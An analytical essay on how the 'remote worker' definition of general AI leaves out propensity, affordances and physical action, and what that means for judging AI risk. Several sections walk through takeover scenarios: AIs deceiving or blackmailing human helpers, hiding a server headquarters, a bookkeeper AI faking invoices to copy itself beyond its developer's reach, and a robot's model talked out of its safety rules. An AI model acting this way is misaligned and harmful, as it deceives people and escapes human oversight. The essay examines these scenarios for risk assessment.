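# What the remote-worker definition of general AI leaves out for risk assessment

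## The definition of general AI as a remote worker

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on how to tell when a system qualifies. Under the remote-worker definition, which has become common in the AI industry, a system qualifies when it can do essentially any job a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. Companies use this definition to describe what they are trying to build, forecasters use it to predict the timing of AI's economic effects, and some people now use it to mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

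The earliest definition of AGI looked quite different.

### From military operations to desk work

The term first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. There it meant AI systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason from broad knowledge, and can take over in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or have any skill its job did not require.

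Gubrud worried that a fully automated arms industry and army would remove the limits people place on war. People get tired, make mistakes and go home at night, and some refuse to fight. So the first definition of AGI was already about physical danger. Even here, though, the AI replaces only people's brains, and it needs no body of its own as long as somebody connects it to the mine or the aeroplane.

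Physical tasks gradually dropped out of the definition over the next two decades. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", traces part of the change to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI" from 2001. They used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which excludes tasks that require a body.

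OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this covers a good deal of physical work, such as plumbing. But Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not interpret the definition literally.

Morris and colleagues then made the exclusion of physical tasks explicit. They reviewed nine definitions and drew six principles from them. One is to focus on cognitive tasks and on "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI.

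In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. In the first, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he predicted that chatbots would become a "drop-in remote worker" once developers had fixed three shortcomings. Models at the time knew nothing about the company they were working for, could not stay on a task for more than a few minutes' worth of thinking, and could not use a computer the way a person does. With those problems solved, an AI could join a firm, attend its video calls, message colleagues and spend weeks finishing a project on its own. AGI, as he describes it, would automate "basically all cognitive jobs (think: all jobs that could be done remotely)".

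Four months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar but much more capable system, which he called "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use every interface open to a person working virtually, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Unlike a single remote worker, it runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

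In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and educator, turned the idea into what he calls the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, who has a computer with a browser and video-call software. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would. Ng compares the set-up to a remote worker without a webcam.

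By the autumn of 2026, at least one company was talking as if it had achieved general AI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the launch material called Astra "the world's best computer use model", meaning that it navigates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker does. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test.

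### Why it narrowed and why people like it

The definition narrowed mainly because robots were slow to improve. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things humans find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Computers were doing difficult mathematics long before any robot could reliably fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved recently and we are not especially good at it.

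The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects the paradox to the definition in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). She recounts that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Earlier ideas were much broader. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would "grease a car" and "play office politics", and the later "coffee test" required a machine that could walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee.

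The remote-worker definition leaves out physical abilities because they were holding up progress toward general AI. Morris and colleagues give much the same reason, that physical abilities seemed to lag behind the rest. That is a fair reason for leaving robots out of a measure of progress in AI research, but it has no bearing on whether physical action matters for harm.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can now perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to automation, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even under highly controlled conditions.

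The remote-worker definition also has advantages. A remote worker is easier to picture than "general intelligence", and the definition doesn't require anyone to settle whether the machine understands anything or is conscious. It also lends itself to testing. Ng complains that ordinary AI benchmarks fix their questions in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to them, whereas a judge who invents a new job each time is much harder to prepare for. Several benchmarks now take a middle course and give AI systems samples of paid remote work. The definition also provides a unit of measurement, since employers already put a price on jobs. The idea of using employment as a yardstick is older than the remote-worker definition. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes an "employment test" from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

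In discussing OpenAI's wording, Morris and colleagues question whether economic value captures all of intelligence. Emotional intelligence, for example, has no clear market value of its own, although it may be reflected indirectly in what a good chief executive earns. This gap is at least as much of a problem for risk assessment, because the ability to win people's confidence is useful for more than running a company.

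### Borrowing the definition to judge danger

Most of these definitions, though not Gubrud's, come from people who wanted to forecast economic change or measure technical progress. Ng hoped a clear test would reduce the hype around AGI before it contributed to an investment bubble. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses the benefits of powerful AI, including how much faster medicine or economic development might progress in the five to ten years after it arrives.

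From the start, OpenAI's Charter has made a safety commitment depend on an economic definition of AGI. The Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) borrows the definition most plainly. It reprints the definition from Amodei's earlier essay on the benefits of powerful AI, this time to discuss the risks, and presents it as the level of AI that "raises civilizational concerns". Amodei addresses the AI's lack of a body by arguing that it could seize existing robots or build new ones. This is a short version of the sufficiency argument, which holds that an AI able to do all remote work could get everything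 else it needs from people and machines.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, surveys the competing definitions of general AI in *AGI*, a briefing for general readers. It settles on AI that can do "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert, even when a project takes months. The briefing then considers how such a system might help to develop biological weapons, run cyberattacks, manipulate opinion or escape human control. Some of these scenarios depend on things outside the definition. The biological weapons scenario includes getting hold of dangerous materials and guiding work in a laboratory. In the loss-of-control scenario, AI systems are running corporate, military or government functions, which gives them power and resources to misuse. Expert skill at non-physical work may be why somebody gives an AI that position, but the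 definition covers only the skill.

### Where the wordings differ

People often treat these definitions as interchangeable. For forecasting the economy that may do little harm, but for judging risk the differences are large.

| Source | How much work | Compared with whom | Machines run through a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Essentially any industrial or military operation | The human brain | Yes: aircraft, mines, factories |
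| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Skilled adults, at several levels | Not stated; physical ability optional |
| Aschenbrenner | Basically all remote jobs | An AI researcher or engineer | Not stated; robotics may take longer |
| Amodei | Anything a person can do working virtually | The most capable humans | Yes: tools, robots, laboratory equipment |
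| Ng | Any computer-based work a judge sets | A skilled professional | Not stated |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Experts | Not stated; robotics a possible later result |

An AI could meet a definition that requires it to do most remote jobs, rather than all of them, and still be very bad at the few that matter for a catastrophe, such as virology or breaking into computer networks. It could also be dangerous because it excels at those few, yet fail the definition because it can't do ordinary jobs such as a travel agent's. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which skills arrive may matter for safety, and give the example of a system that learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns much ethics.

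The word "most" in OpenAI's Charter is also vague about physical work. It does not strictly require any, but an AI that does none has very little room to fall short elsewhere. Anthropic estimates that the three-quarters of physical tasks attributed to robots fill 34% of American working hours. If that three-quarters is itself a share of working time, all physical tasks together fill about 45%. If hours are also a fair stand-in for value, an AI with no robots could meet OpenAI's wording by outperforming people at about nine-tenths of the remaining work.

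Definitions of general AI also differ in which humans they compare the AI with. Morris and colleagues specify this by percentile, counting only adults who have the skill in question. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, and "Exceptional" the 99th. They place OpenAI's definition at about the Exceptional level and Legg's at Competent. An AI that matches an average remote worker in every field would severely disrupt the labour market, but it would probably not invent a weapon that specialists could not, whereas the system Amodei describes might. A forecast that "AGI" will arrive in a given year therefore means little for safety unless we know which of these two systems the forecaster means.

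How much the AI's lack of a body matters depends on the last column of the table. Many people already use a computer to fly drones, run automated laboratories and order chemicals. If that counts as remote work, the definition includes a fair amount of physical action, and the AI is limited by which machines people have connected to the network. If it does not, the definition describes a system that produces documents, code and conversation, and any threat involving physical harm needs someone or something else to carry out the physical steps.

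### The vocabulary of risk

Sorting out such cases takes a few terms that the definition does not supply. Suppose that a firm employs an AI as its bookkeeper.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, given suitable tools and prompting. If the bookkeeper can produce a convincing fake invoice when a tester asks for one, it has that capability, even if it never fakes anything at work. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. If the bookkeeper is told only to make the accounts balance, it might fake an invoice one time in fifty, or never. An *affordance* is something a system's surroundings let it do, through its tools, accounts, money, permissions and contacts. If the bookkeeper can release payments without a second signature, it can use a fake invoice to steal money.

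A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause serious harm. In one example, the bookkeeper pays a sham supplier, uses the money to rent servers, and runs a copy of itself there, out of its developer's reach. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A company might promise to tighten its security before it releases any model that can carry out the entire fraud unaided. Anthropic has based a threshold on the work of a fully remote researcher, and others have proposed thresholds unrelated to jobs.

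In these terms, the remote-worker definition covers capability but not propensity, so an honest bookkeeper and a crooked one would both pass Ng's test if their work was equally good. It assumes some affordances, namely a computer, an internet connection, and in Amodei's version the means to order materials and give people directions. It leaves out others on purpose. Morris and colleagues want to count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment brings in "non-technical hurdles such as legal and social considerations". That seems right for scoring progress in AI research. In the bookkeeper's case, though, the second signature is one of those hurdles, and the fraud depends on whether the firm requires it.

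## The argument that a remote worker can obtain everything else it needs

A firm that requires a second signature on every payment has not necessarily stopped its AI bookkeeper, because the bookkeeper can ask a colleague to sign. It might lie about the invoice, or offer the colleague a share of the money. The sufficiency argument extends this reasoning to everything the remote-worker definition leaves out. It has three premises:

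1. People or machines can supply whatever a harmful plan requires beyond work at a computer.
2. Someone sitting at a computer can hire or persuade those people and operate those machines.
3. An AI that can do all remote work can do that hiring, persuading and operating.

Anyone who accepts all three should conclude that the definition leaves out nothing important for judging danger. An AI without a body can use robots or hire people, and if it can't hold a lease, it can find someone who can.

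None of this requires exotic technology, since recruiters, purchasing managers and drone pilots already do such work through a screen. Amodei observes that people often act for others they have never met, and adds that AIs could manipulate "(or simply pay)" large numbers of humans to do things in the physical world.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The AI he describes has no body, but it can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky thinks ordinary human ability would be enough, because there would be so many copies of the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier imagined a more capable AI, with "cognitive superpowers", that could invent weapons no army could resist.

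He bases the number of copies on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run it for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Amodei describes millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would be a workforce of roughly similar size.

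The obvious objection is that people would switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would look for a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them or promising to treat them well once AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Alternatively, the AIs might exploit security holes at the company running them and make its server farm look busy with the company's work.

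Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if people deliberately run very few AIs. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and make money by trading. It might look like a small finance firm renting computers. Little of this requires anyone to turn up in person. He notes that customers can rent servers from Amazon without a visit, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and wire the money.

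Karnofsky calls the details speculative and says he is assuming that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He only wants to show that they could succeed. But two important parts of his argument come from outside the remote-worker definition. The AIs' hostility is a propensity, and their numbers depend on an affordance, since somebody has to let them use the hardware or fail to stop them. A single AI on one rented computer, with no other AIs to conspire with, also meets the definition and is a much weaker opponent.

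### Where the premises are weak

Under the first premise, people can supply whatever the AI lacks, but the helper often keeps control of what they supply. If an ally signs the lease on the headquarters, for example, the ally is the tenant and can let the police in. Ordinary companies also depend on employees who might turn against them, but they can rely on contracts and courts. AIs carrying out a secret plan can't, so Karnofsky's AIs would have to rely on threats, money and promises.

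The second premise has a similar problem, which is that people can refuse to help, or report the request. How much this matters depends on how many helpers the plan needs and how suspicious the request looks. Suppose an AI approaches strangers one at a time. Each stranger agrees to help with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If the strangers decide independently, the chance of recruiting *k* helpers before anyone makes a report is

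$$\left(\frac{a}{a+r}\right)^k.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one stranger in ten agrees to help the AI and one in a hundred reports the request. The AI then has a 62% chance of recruiting five helpers undetected, but only a 15% chance of recruiting twenty. If the request looks like an ordinary paid errand, perhaps one stranger in ten thousand would report it, and the chance of recruiting twenty rises to 98%.

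This model is crude, since people who agree may change their minds later and the police may ignore a report. Still, it suggests that the second premise is much more plausible for plans that an AI can divide into innocent-looking errands, such as renting an office. Growing a dangerous pathogen is harder to disguise, at least from anyone with the training to do it.

Helpers are also slow. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that the response time of the physical world may limit an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person. A hired technician still needs days to run an experiment, and the delay gives people more time to notice what the AI is doing.

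Some steps also require a legally recognised party, such as a person or a registered company. An AI could use a stolen identity or act through a willing human, so this requirement makes those steps harder but not impossible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about authority in general. A system may have technical access beyond what its operators have authorised, or it may influence the person who holds the power to decide.

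The third premise is nearly true by definition for an AI that can do every remote job, because recruiting is one of those jobs. But an AI that can do 80% of a sample of remote projects may not be able to recruit anyone, since recruiting may be in the other 20% or missing from the sample. People who cite the sufficiency argument in support of a benchmark usually rely on a premise about an AI that can do every remote job, and nobody has tested such an AI.

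The sufficiency argument also doesn't show that a system is safe if it can do only some of a remote worker's tasks. Such a system might be very good at recruiting and defrauding people but bad at arranging travel. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that a system can do serious harm without broad superiority if it has the right specialised abilities or influences important decisions.

### What RAND concluded an AI would need

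In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

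Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Pathogens are a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Climate change driven by carbon dioxide would also leave survivors, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable with a few hundred million tons, less than the amount of plastic that factories already make every year.

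Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed, and the team concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

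Only persuasion and concealment clearly fall within the remote-worker definition. The objective is a propensity rather than a skill. Whether the AI could control a chemical plant depends partly on its skill at breaking into the plant's computers and partly on what the owners have connected to the network. Running a power station after its staff have died is physical work, which the definition excludes.

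RAND partly accepts the sufficiency argument. Its report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, says an AI could act physically through either "the assistance of humans" or generally capable robots. An AI can pay people to spread a disease, but the disease would kill both them and the people who keep the electricity on. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

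That is a strong objection to the first premise, but it applies mainly to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control this way could kill the survivors later, by any method and at any speed. The Observatory also thinks RAND overemphasises robots, since an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people instead.

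The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than causing extinction. If people remain alive and obedient, they can keep maintaining the power stations, so the AI may not need to survive without them. But the deaths in Rotterdam were only a small part of why the Dutch surrendered. A German army was already in the country, and its aircraft could bomb another city. An AI would need some comparable force before a small number of deaths could have that effect. Operating without human upkeep may also become easier over time. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries.

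### Three kinds of omission

RAND's list includes a motive, some skills and control over other people's property. Adding more abilities to the remote-worker definition would cover only some of these. Something can be missing from the definition, or from tests based on it, in three ways.

The definition does not cover tasks that a person could not do from home, such as unpacking boxes or repairing a generator. A robot might be able to do them, but an AI without a robot can at best arrange for somebody else to do the work.

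The definition includes other abilities that go untested. A person working from home may spend six months winning over a supplier, so an AI that fully meets the definition must be able to do that too. An afternoon's test with no real supplier will not show whether it can. The sufficiency argument does not help, because its premise is that the AI has every remote ability.

Finally, some of the things a system needs have to be granted by somebody else and are not abilities of the system. A recruiter who loses their job is as skilled as they were the day before, but can no longer offer anyone a contract, because the offers depended on the employer's name, money and legal status. Practising recruitment will not bring those back.

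Imagining an AI copied onto another computer is a rough way to tell its abilities from the other things it has. The copy can write and negotiate as well as the original, but it does not automatically get the original's job, bank balance or goodwill with customers. Sienicki and Sienicki write that cognitive capability "does not automatically confer physical, economic, institutional, or political power". They treat a system's effective power as depending on its autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, as well as on its capabilities and surroundings, but they don't try to estimate how much each contributes.

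Forecasters also distinguish between what AI can do and what people let it do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability from operational deployment, and both from the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to forecasters defining it differently or predicting different stages.

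This doesn't refute Karnofsky, whose AIs might get money and property by deceiving people instead of waiting for employers to adopt them. It does mean that anyone who wants to show that an AI is dangerous has to explain how it would get money and property. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that more capable AI is automatically more powerful. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they conclude that safety depends mostly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

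The distinction also affects what a risk assessor should do. A better benchmark can show whether an AI is good at negotiating with suppliers, but the assessor has to look at how people have deployed the AI to find out whether it has a company credit card.

### Opening a small shop

Suppose somebody gives an AI a budget and asks it to open a small stationery shop. The AI meets the remote-worker definition, but it has no robot and is not a legal person. The table divides each step into remote work, physical work outside the definition, and things that are not abilities.

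| Step | Remote work | Outside the definition | Not an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find premises | Search listings, compare rents, question agents | Visit and check for damp | None |
| Sign a lease | Negotiate the rent and repairs | Collect the keys | Being a tenant whom the landlord can sue |
| Open a bank account | Compare banks and fill in forms | Attend a branch, if the bank insists | Being a customer whom the bank can accept |
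| Hire staff | Advertise, interview by video, set wages | Show new staff round the shop | Being an employer who legally owes the wages |
| Stock shelves | Predict demand and order pens | Unpack the boxes | Having a supplier's account or credit |
| Answer an inspector | Produce records and explain mistakes | Open the storeroom | Being the party who must pay a fine |

Few steps belong wholly to one column. The AI can write a good lease and type a name on it, as Karnofsky suggests, but the landlord wants a tenant who will still be liable for the rent in a year. The AI may explain the shop's records to the inspector better than a human manager would, but it can't unlock the storeroom, and someone else will have to pay any fine.

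The remote work also varies in how easy it is to test. A tester can give an AI fifty property listings and check whether it picks a sensible one, and can check a bank's forms just as easily. Hiring is much harder to test, because a realistic test would need real applicants and several months to see whether they were reliable. Negotiating with a landlord and reassuring an inspector are also hard to test, because they depend on how particular people react. The definition includes these abilities, so the AI in this example has them, but a real system with a high benchmark score might not.

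The shop example mostly supports the argument that a remote worker can obtain everything else it needs. Once the AI has hired an assistant, the assistant can collect the keys, unpack the pens and open the storeroom. One willing business partner, or a company with a human director, could sign the lease, open the account and employ the staff. None of this is especially difficult for a legitimate shop.

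The partner could also close the shop, and would have good reason to if it turned out to be a cover for something else. Like the shop, Karnofsky's headquarters would need premises, a tenant, a bank account and probably some staff. His AIs could tell their partner the truth and risk a report to the police. They could also pretend to run an ordinary business, but deliveries of servers, large electricity bills or an inspection of the back room could expose them.

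## Physical action

An AI can affect the physical world in three ways. Even without a body, it can direct people, for example by telling a shop assistant to stock the shelves. It can also operate a machine that somebody else has installed and connected to a network, such as a crane, a drone or a laboratory robot. Third, it can have a body, meaning a machine that it controls from moment to moment, quickly enough to steady a cup that has started to tip.

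A robot arm that waits twenty seconds for each instruction is remote-controlled equipment, but the same arm with a fast onboard controller starts to work like a body.

Of the means of physical action, the remote-worker definition clearly leaves out only having a body. It covers directing people and, at least in Amodei's version, operating machines. So the danger from an AI without a body depends on how much it can do by directing people and operating machines.

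### Could a remote worker learn to run robots?

An economic analysis from July 2026, part of a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, argues that an AI able to do most remote work could probably learn to operate robots as well. Its author reasons that doing all remote work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job, which are most of what a machine operator needs. A person operating an unfamiliar machine becomes passable within hours and proficient within months. An AI that learned no faster could still copy the skill to any number of other machines.

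Large models are too slow to guide fine movements directly. The analyst proposes using a small, fast controller to guide the movements, so that the large model only has to supply judgment. Several robotics companies already build systems this way.

The analyst then asked how much physical work there would be to automate. That depends on what the economy is for, so the analyst imagined one that only reproduces itself, making more chips, robots, power stations and factories. The analyst started from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaced the human workers with equivalent chips and robots. Most of the remaining work is in construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. Jobs such as waiter, babysitter and lawyer nearly disappear because this kind of production doesn't need them.

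For the remaining occupations, the analyst took the detailed work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, and weighted each by the number of people who perform it.

| What the task needs | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the task becomes unnecessary) or a remote worker | More than half |
| Somebody to operate a machine, such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Somebody to perceive, such as by reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8% |
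| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

An AI could take over the 6% if the owners fitted sensors to the machines and let it send the control signals. Fixed sensors could do most of the 8%, with a cheap drone for readings that someone now collects on foot. That leaves the third of the work that needs hands. In the occupations with the most manual work, about half of that work takes place in factories, where designers can remove much of the variation that robots handle badly. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which is particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places. The analyst guesses that an attempt to automate everything today would fail on a few percent of tasks.

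These percentages are less precise than they look. The analyst did not grade the construction tasks one by one, and judged humanoid robots largely from demonstrations in which a person was steering. Such demonstrations show that the hardware can fold a shirt, but not that an AI can control it well enough to do so. The split also leaves out most of the physical work that people care about, including nursing. This omission is reasonable if the question is whether AIs could keep an industrial economy going without people, but it makes physical work look like a smaller part of human jobs than it is.

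The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn to be dexterous. He argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, with some 17,000 mechanoreceptors (sensors that respond to pressure and vibration) in the skin of the hand. Current methods for training robots are not designed to reproduce this sense. In his view, no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity.

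The July analyst agrees that the human hand is remarkable but thinks most tasks do not need one. People with anaesthetised fingertips fumble, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A robot does not have to grip a welding torch, because an engineer can bolt the torch to its arm. Designers of a new factory can also choose connectors that a machine can fit together. The analyst worries about two exceptions, which are routing floppy cables and working by feel in places hidden from view.

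This reply is more convincing for an economy than for an AI conspiracy. A company building a factory in the open can lay out every cable so that robots can handle it easily. An AI that seized an existing power station would have to cope with valves and cabinets designed for human hands, and the analyst accepts that old equipment of this kind would need work by feel for the longest time. Building enough robots would also take several years, according to an earlier estimate in the same series. People would do the hardest manual jobs during those years, and they could change their minds about doing so.

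### Tests of language models on robots

Language models have improved very quickly at controlling robots, but in *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of household robot tasks such as finding a package and passing somebody the butter, the best model completed 40% and people 95%.

A year later, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reported a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steered a simulated arm through 16 tabletop tasks that require memory. In some, the arm had to find an object after somebody had hidden and moved it. In others, it had to repeat a movement from a video. The model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts without any training on the benchmark. The best system on the public leaderboard, which had trained on demonstrations of the tasks, had a success rate of 60.8%.

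Human players had scored 90.5%, but they used a different interface. They chose skills from a menu, and a planner with access to inside information about the simulation carried them out. The model had to output where the gripper should go next, and ordinary motion-planning software then moved the arm. The two scores therefore measure memory and decisions more than dexterity.

The model was also slow, taking 18 seconds per call on average. An arm controlled this way could sort parts on a bench, but it couldn't catch one that rolled off. The simulation paused during each call, but the model still did badly at a task that required it to press a button just as a sliding cube reached its target. It succeeded 54% of the time, against 78% for people. In half of its failures, it touched the button by accident while trying to hover above it.

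*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined where such attempts go wrong. The researchers collected runs of the same model on 12 sets of manipulation tasks, in which it recorded the intended result of each action. A second copy of the model then judged whether each action had worked, and the researchers checked its judgments against human labels for 400 actions. Most failures were physical. The robot failed to grasp or keep hold of an object, misaligned parts when the fit was tight, or bumped into things in a cluttered scene.

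Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. However, Du and colleagues compared each action with the model's stated intention, so this figure leaves out errors in the intention itself. If the model had named the wrong cup and then picked it up, the action would have counted as a success.

The model was fairly good at recovering, fixing 57.7% of its failures during the same attempt. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. It still did worse when it made mistakes, succeeding in 75.1% of attempts with no failed action but only 40.3% of those with one or two. For a risk assessor, the recovery rate may be more informative than the success rate, because a clumsy robot that can keep trying will eventually open most doors, although someone may notice the repeated attempts.

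Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog suggest that a model could get around its slow responses by helping people program the robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics split into two teams and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to the company's model Claude took about half as long as the other team.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then let a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, control the dog almost entirely on its own. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that every team had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the earlier teams with Claude and 361 minutes for those without. It connected to the dog's sensors and wrote programs to control it, which can run at the machine's own speed. Writing programs to move a robot is ordinary software work, well within the remote-worker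 definition.

People who knew robotics would presumably have beaten both teams of employees, so the comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The model also failed to fetch the ball. Benzinga quoted Anthropic as cautioning that the latest models still struggled to move the ball precisely, and that the result did not mean language models had "solved robotics".

Robots also create dangers that have little to do with general ability. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews the risks of AI systems with bodies and reports that a user can talk the language model running a commercial robot out of its safety rules. The user could then direct the robot to run into people or set off explosives. Robots can also cause accidents without anyone intending harm. In one of the paper's examples, a humanoid fails to predict that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted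 table. A robot can do this sort of damage even if it is hopeless at remote work, so a test based on remote jobs would not detect the danger.

### Automating remote work without robots

Robots may stay too clumsy or too expensive for most physical jobs for years. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated what would happen to the American economy if AI automated only the work that people can do entirely from home with a computer. It used a language model to label the tasks in O*NET and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. It then put this share into a standard formula for economic output:

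$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote labour and *N* is the amount of non-remote labour. The share parameter *α* is 0.34, and *A* is a scale factor for technology. The parameter *ρ* sets the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. If the elasticity is low, extra remote workers are of little use without people on site.

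Epoch AI assumed that the supply of remote labour would grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and that half of the displaced remote workers would move into other jobs. Output would about double with an elasticity of 0.5, which Epoch AI considers pessimistic, and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10, which it considers more likely.

The pessimistic estimate stops near a doubling because physical labour becomes scarce, and adding another billion AIs then makes almost no difference. Output and both kinds of labour start at 1. An elasticity of 0.5 makes *ρ* equal to −1, so as remote labour grows without limit, output approaches *N*/0.66, where *N* is physical labour. If nobody changes jobs, that is about 1.5. If half of the former remote workers take physical jobs, *N* rises by about a quarter and output approaches 1.9.

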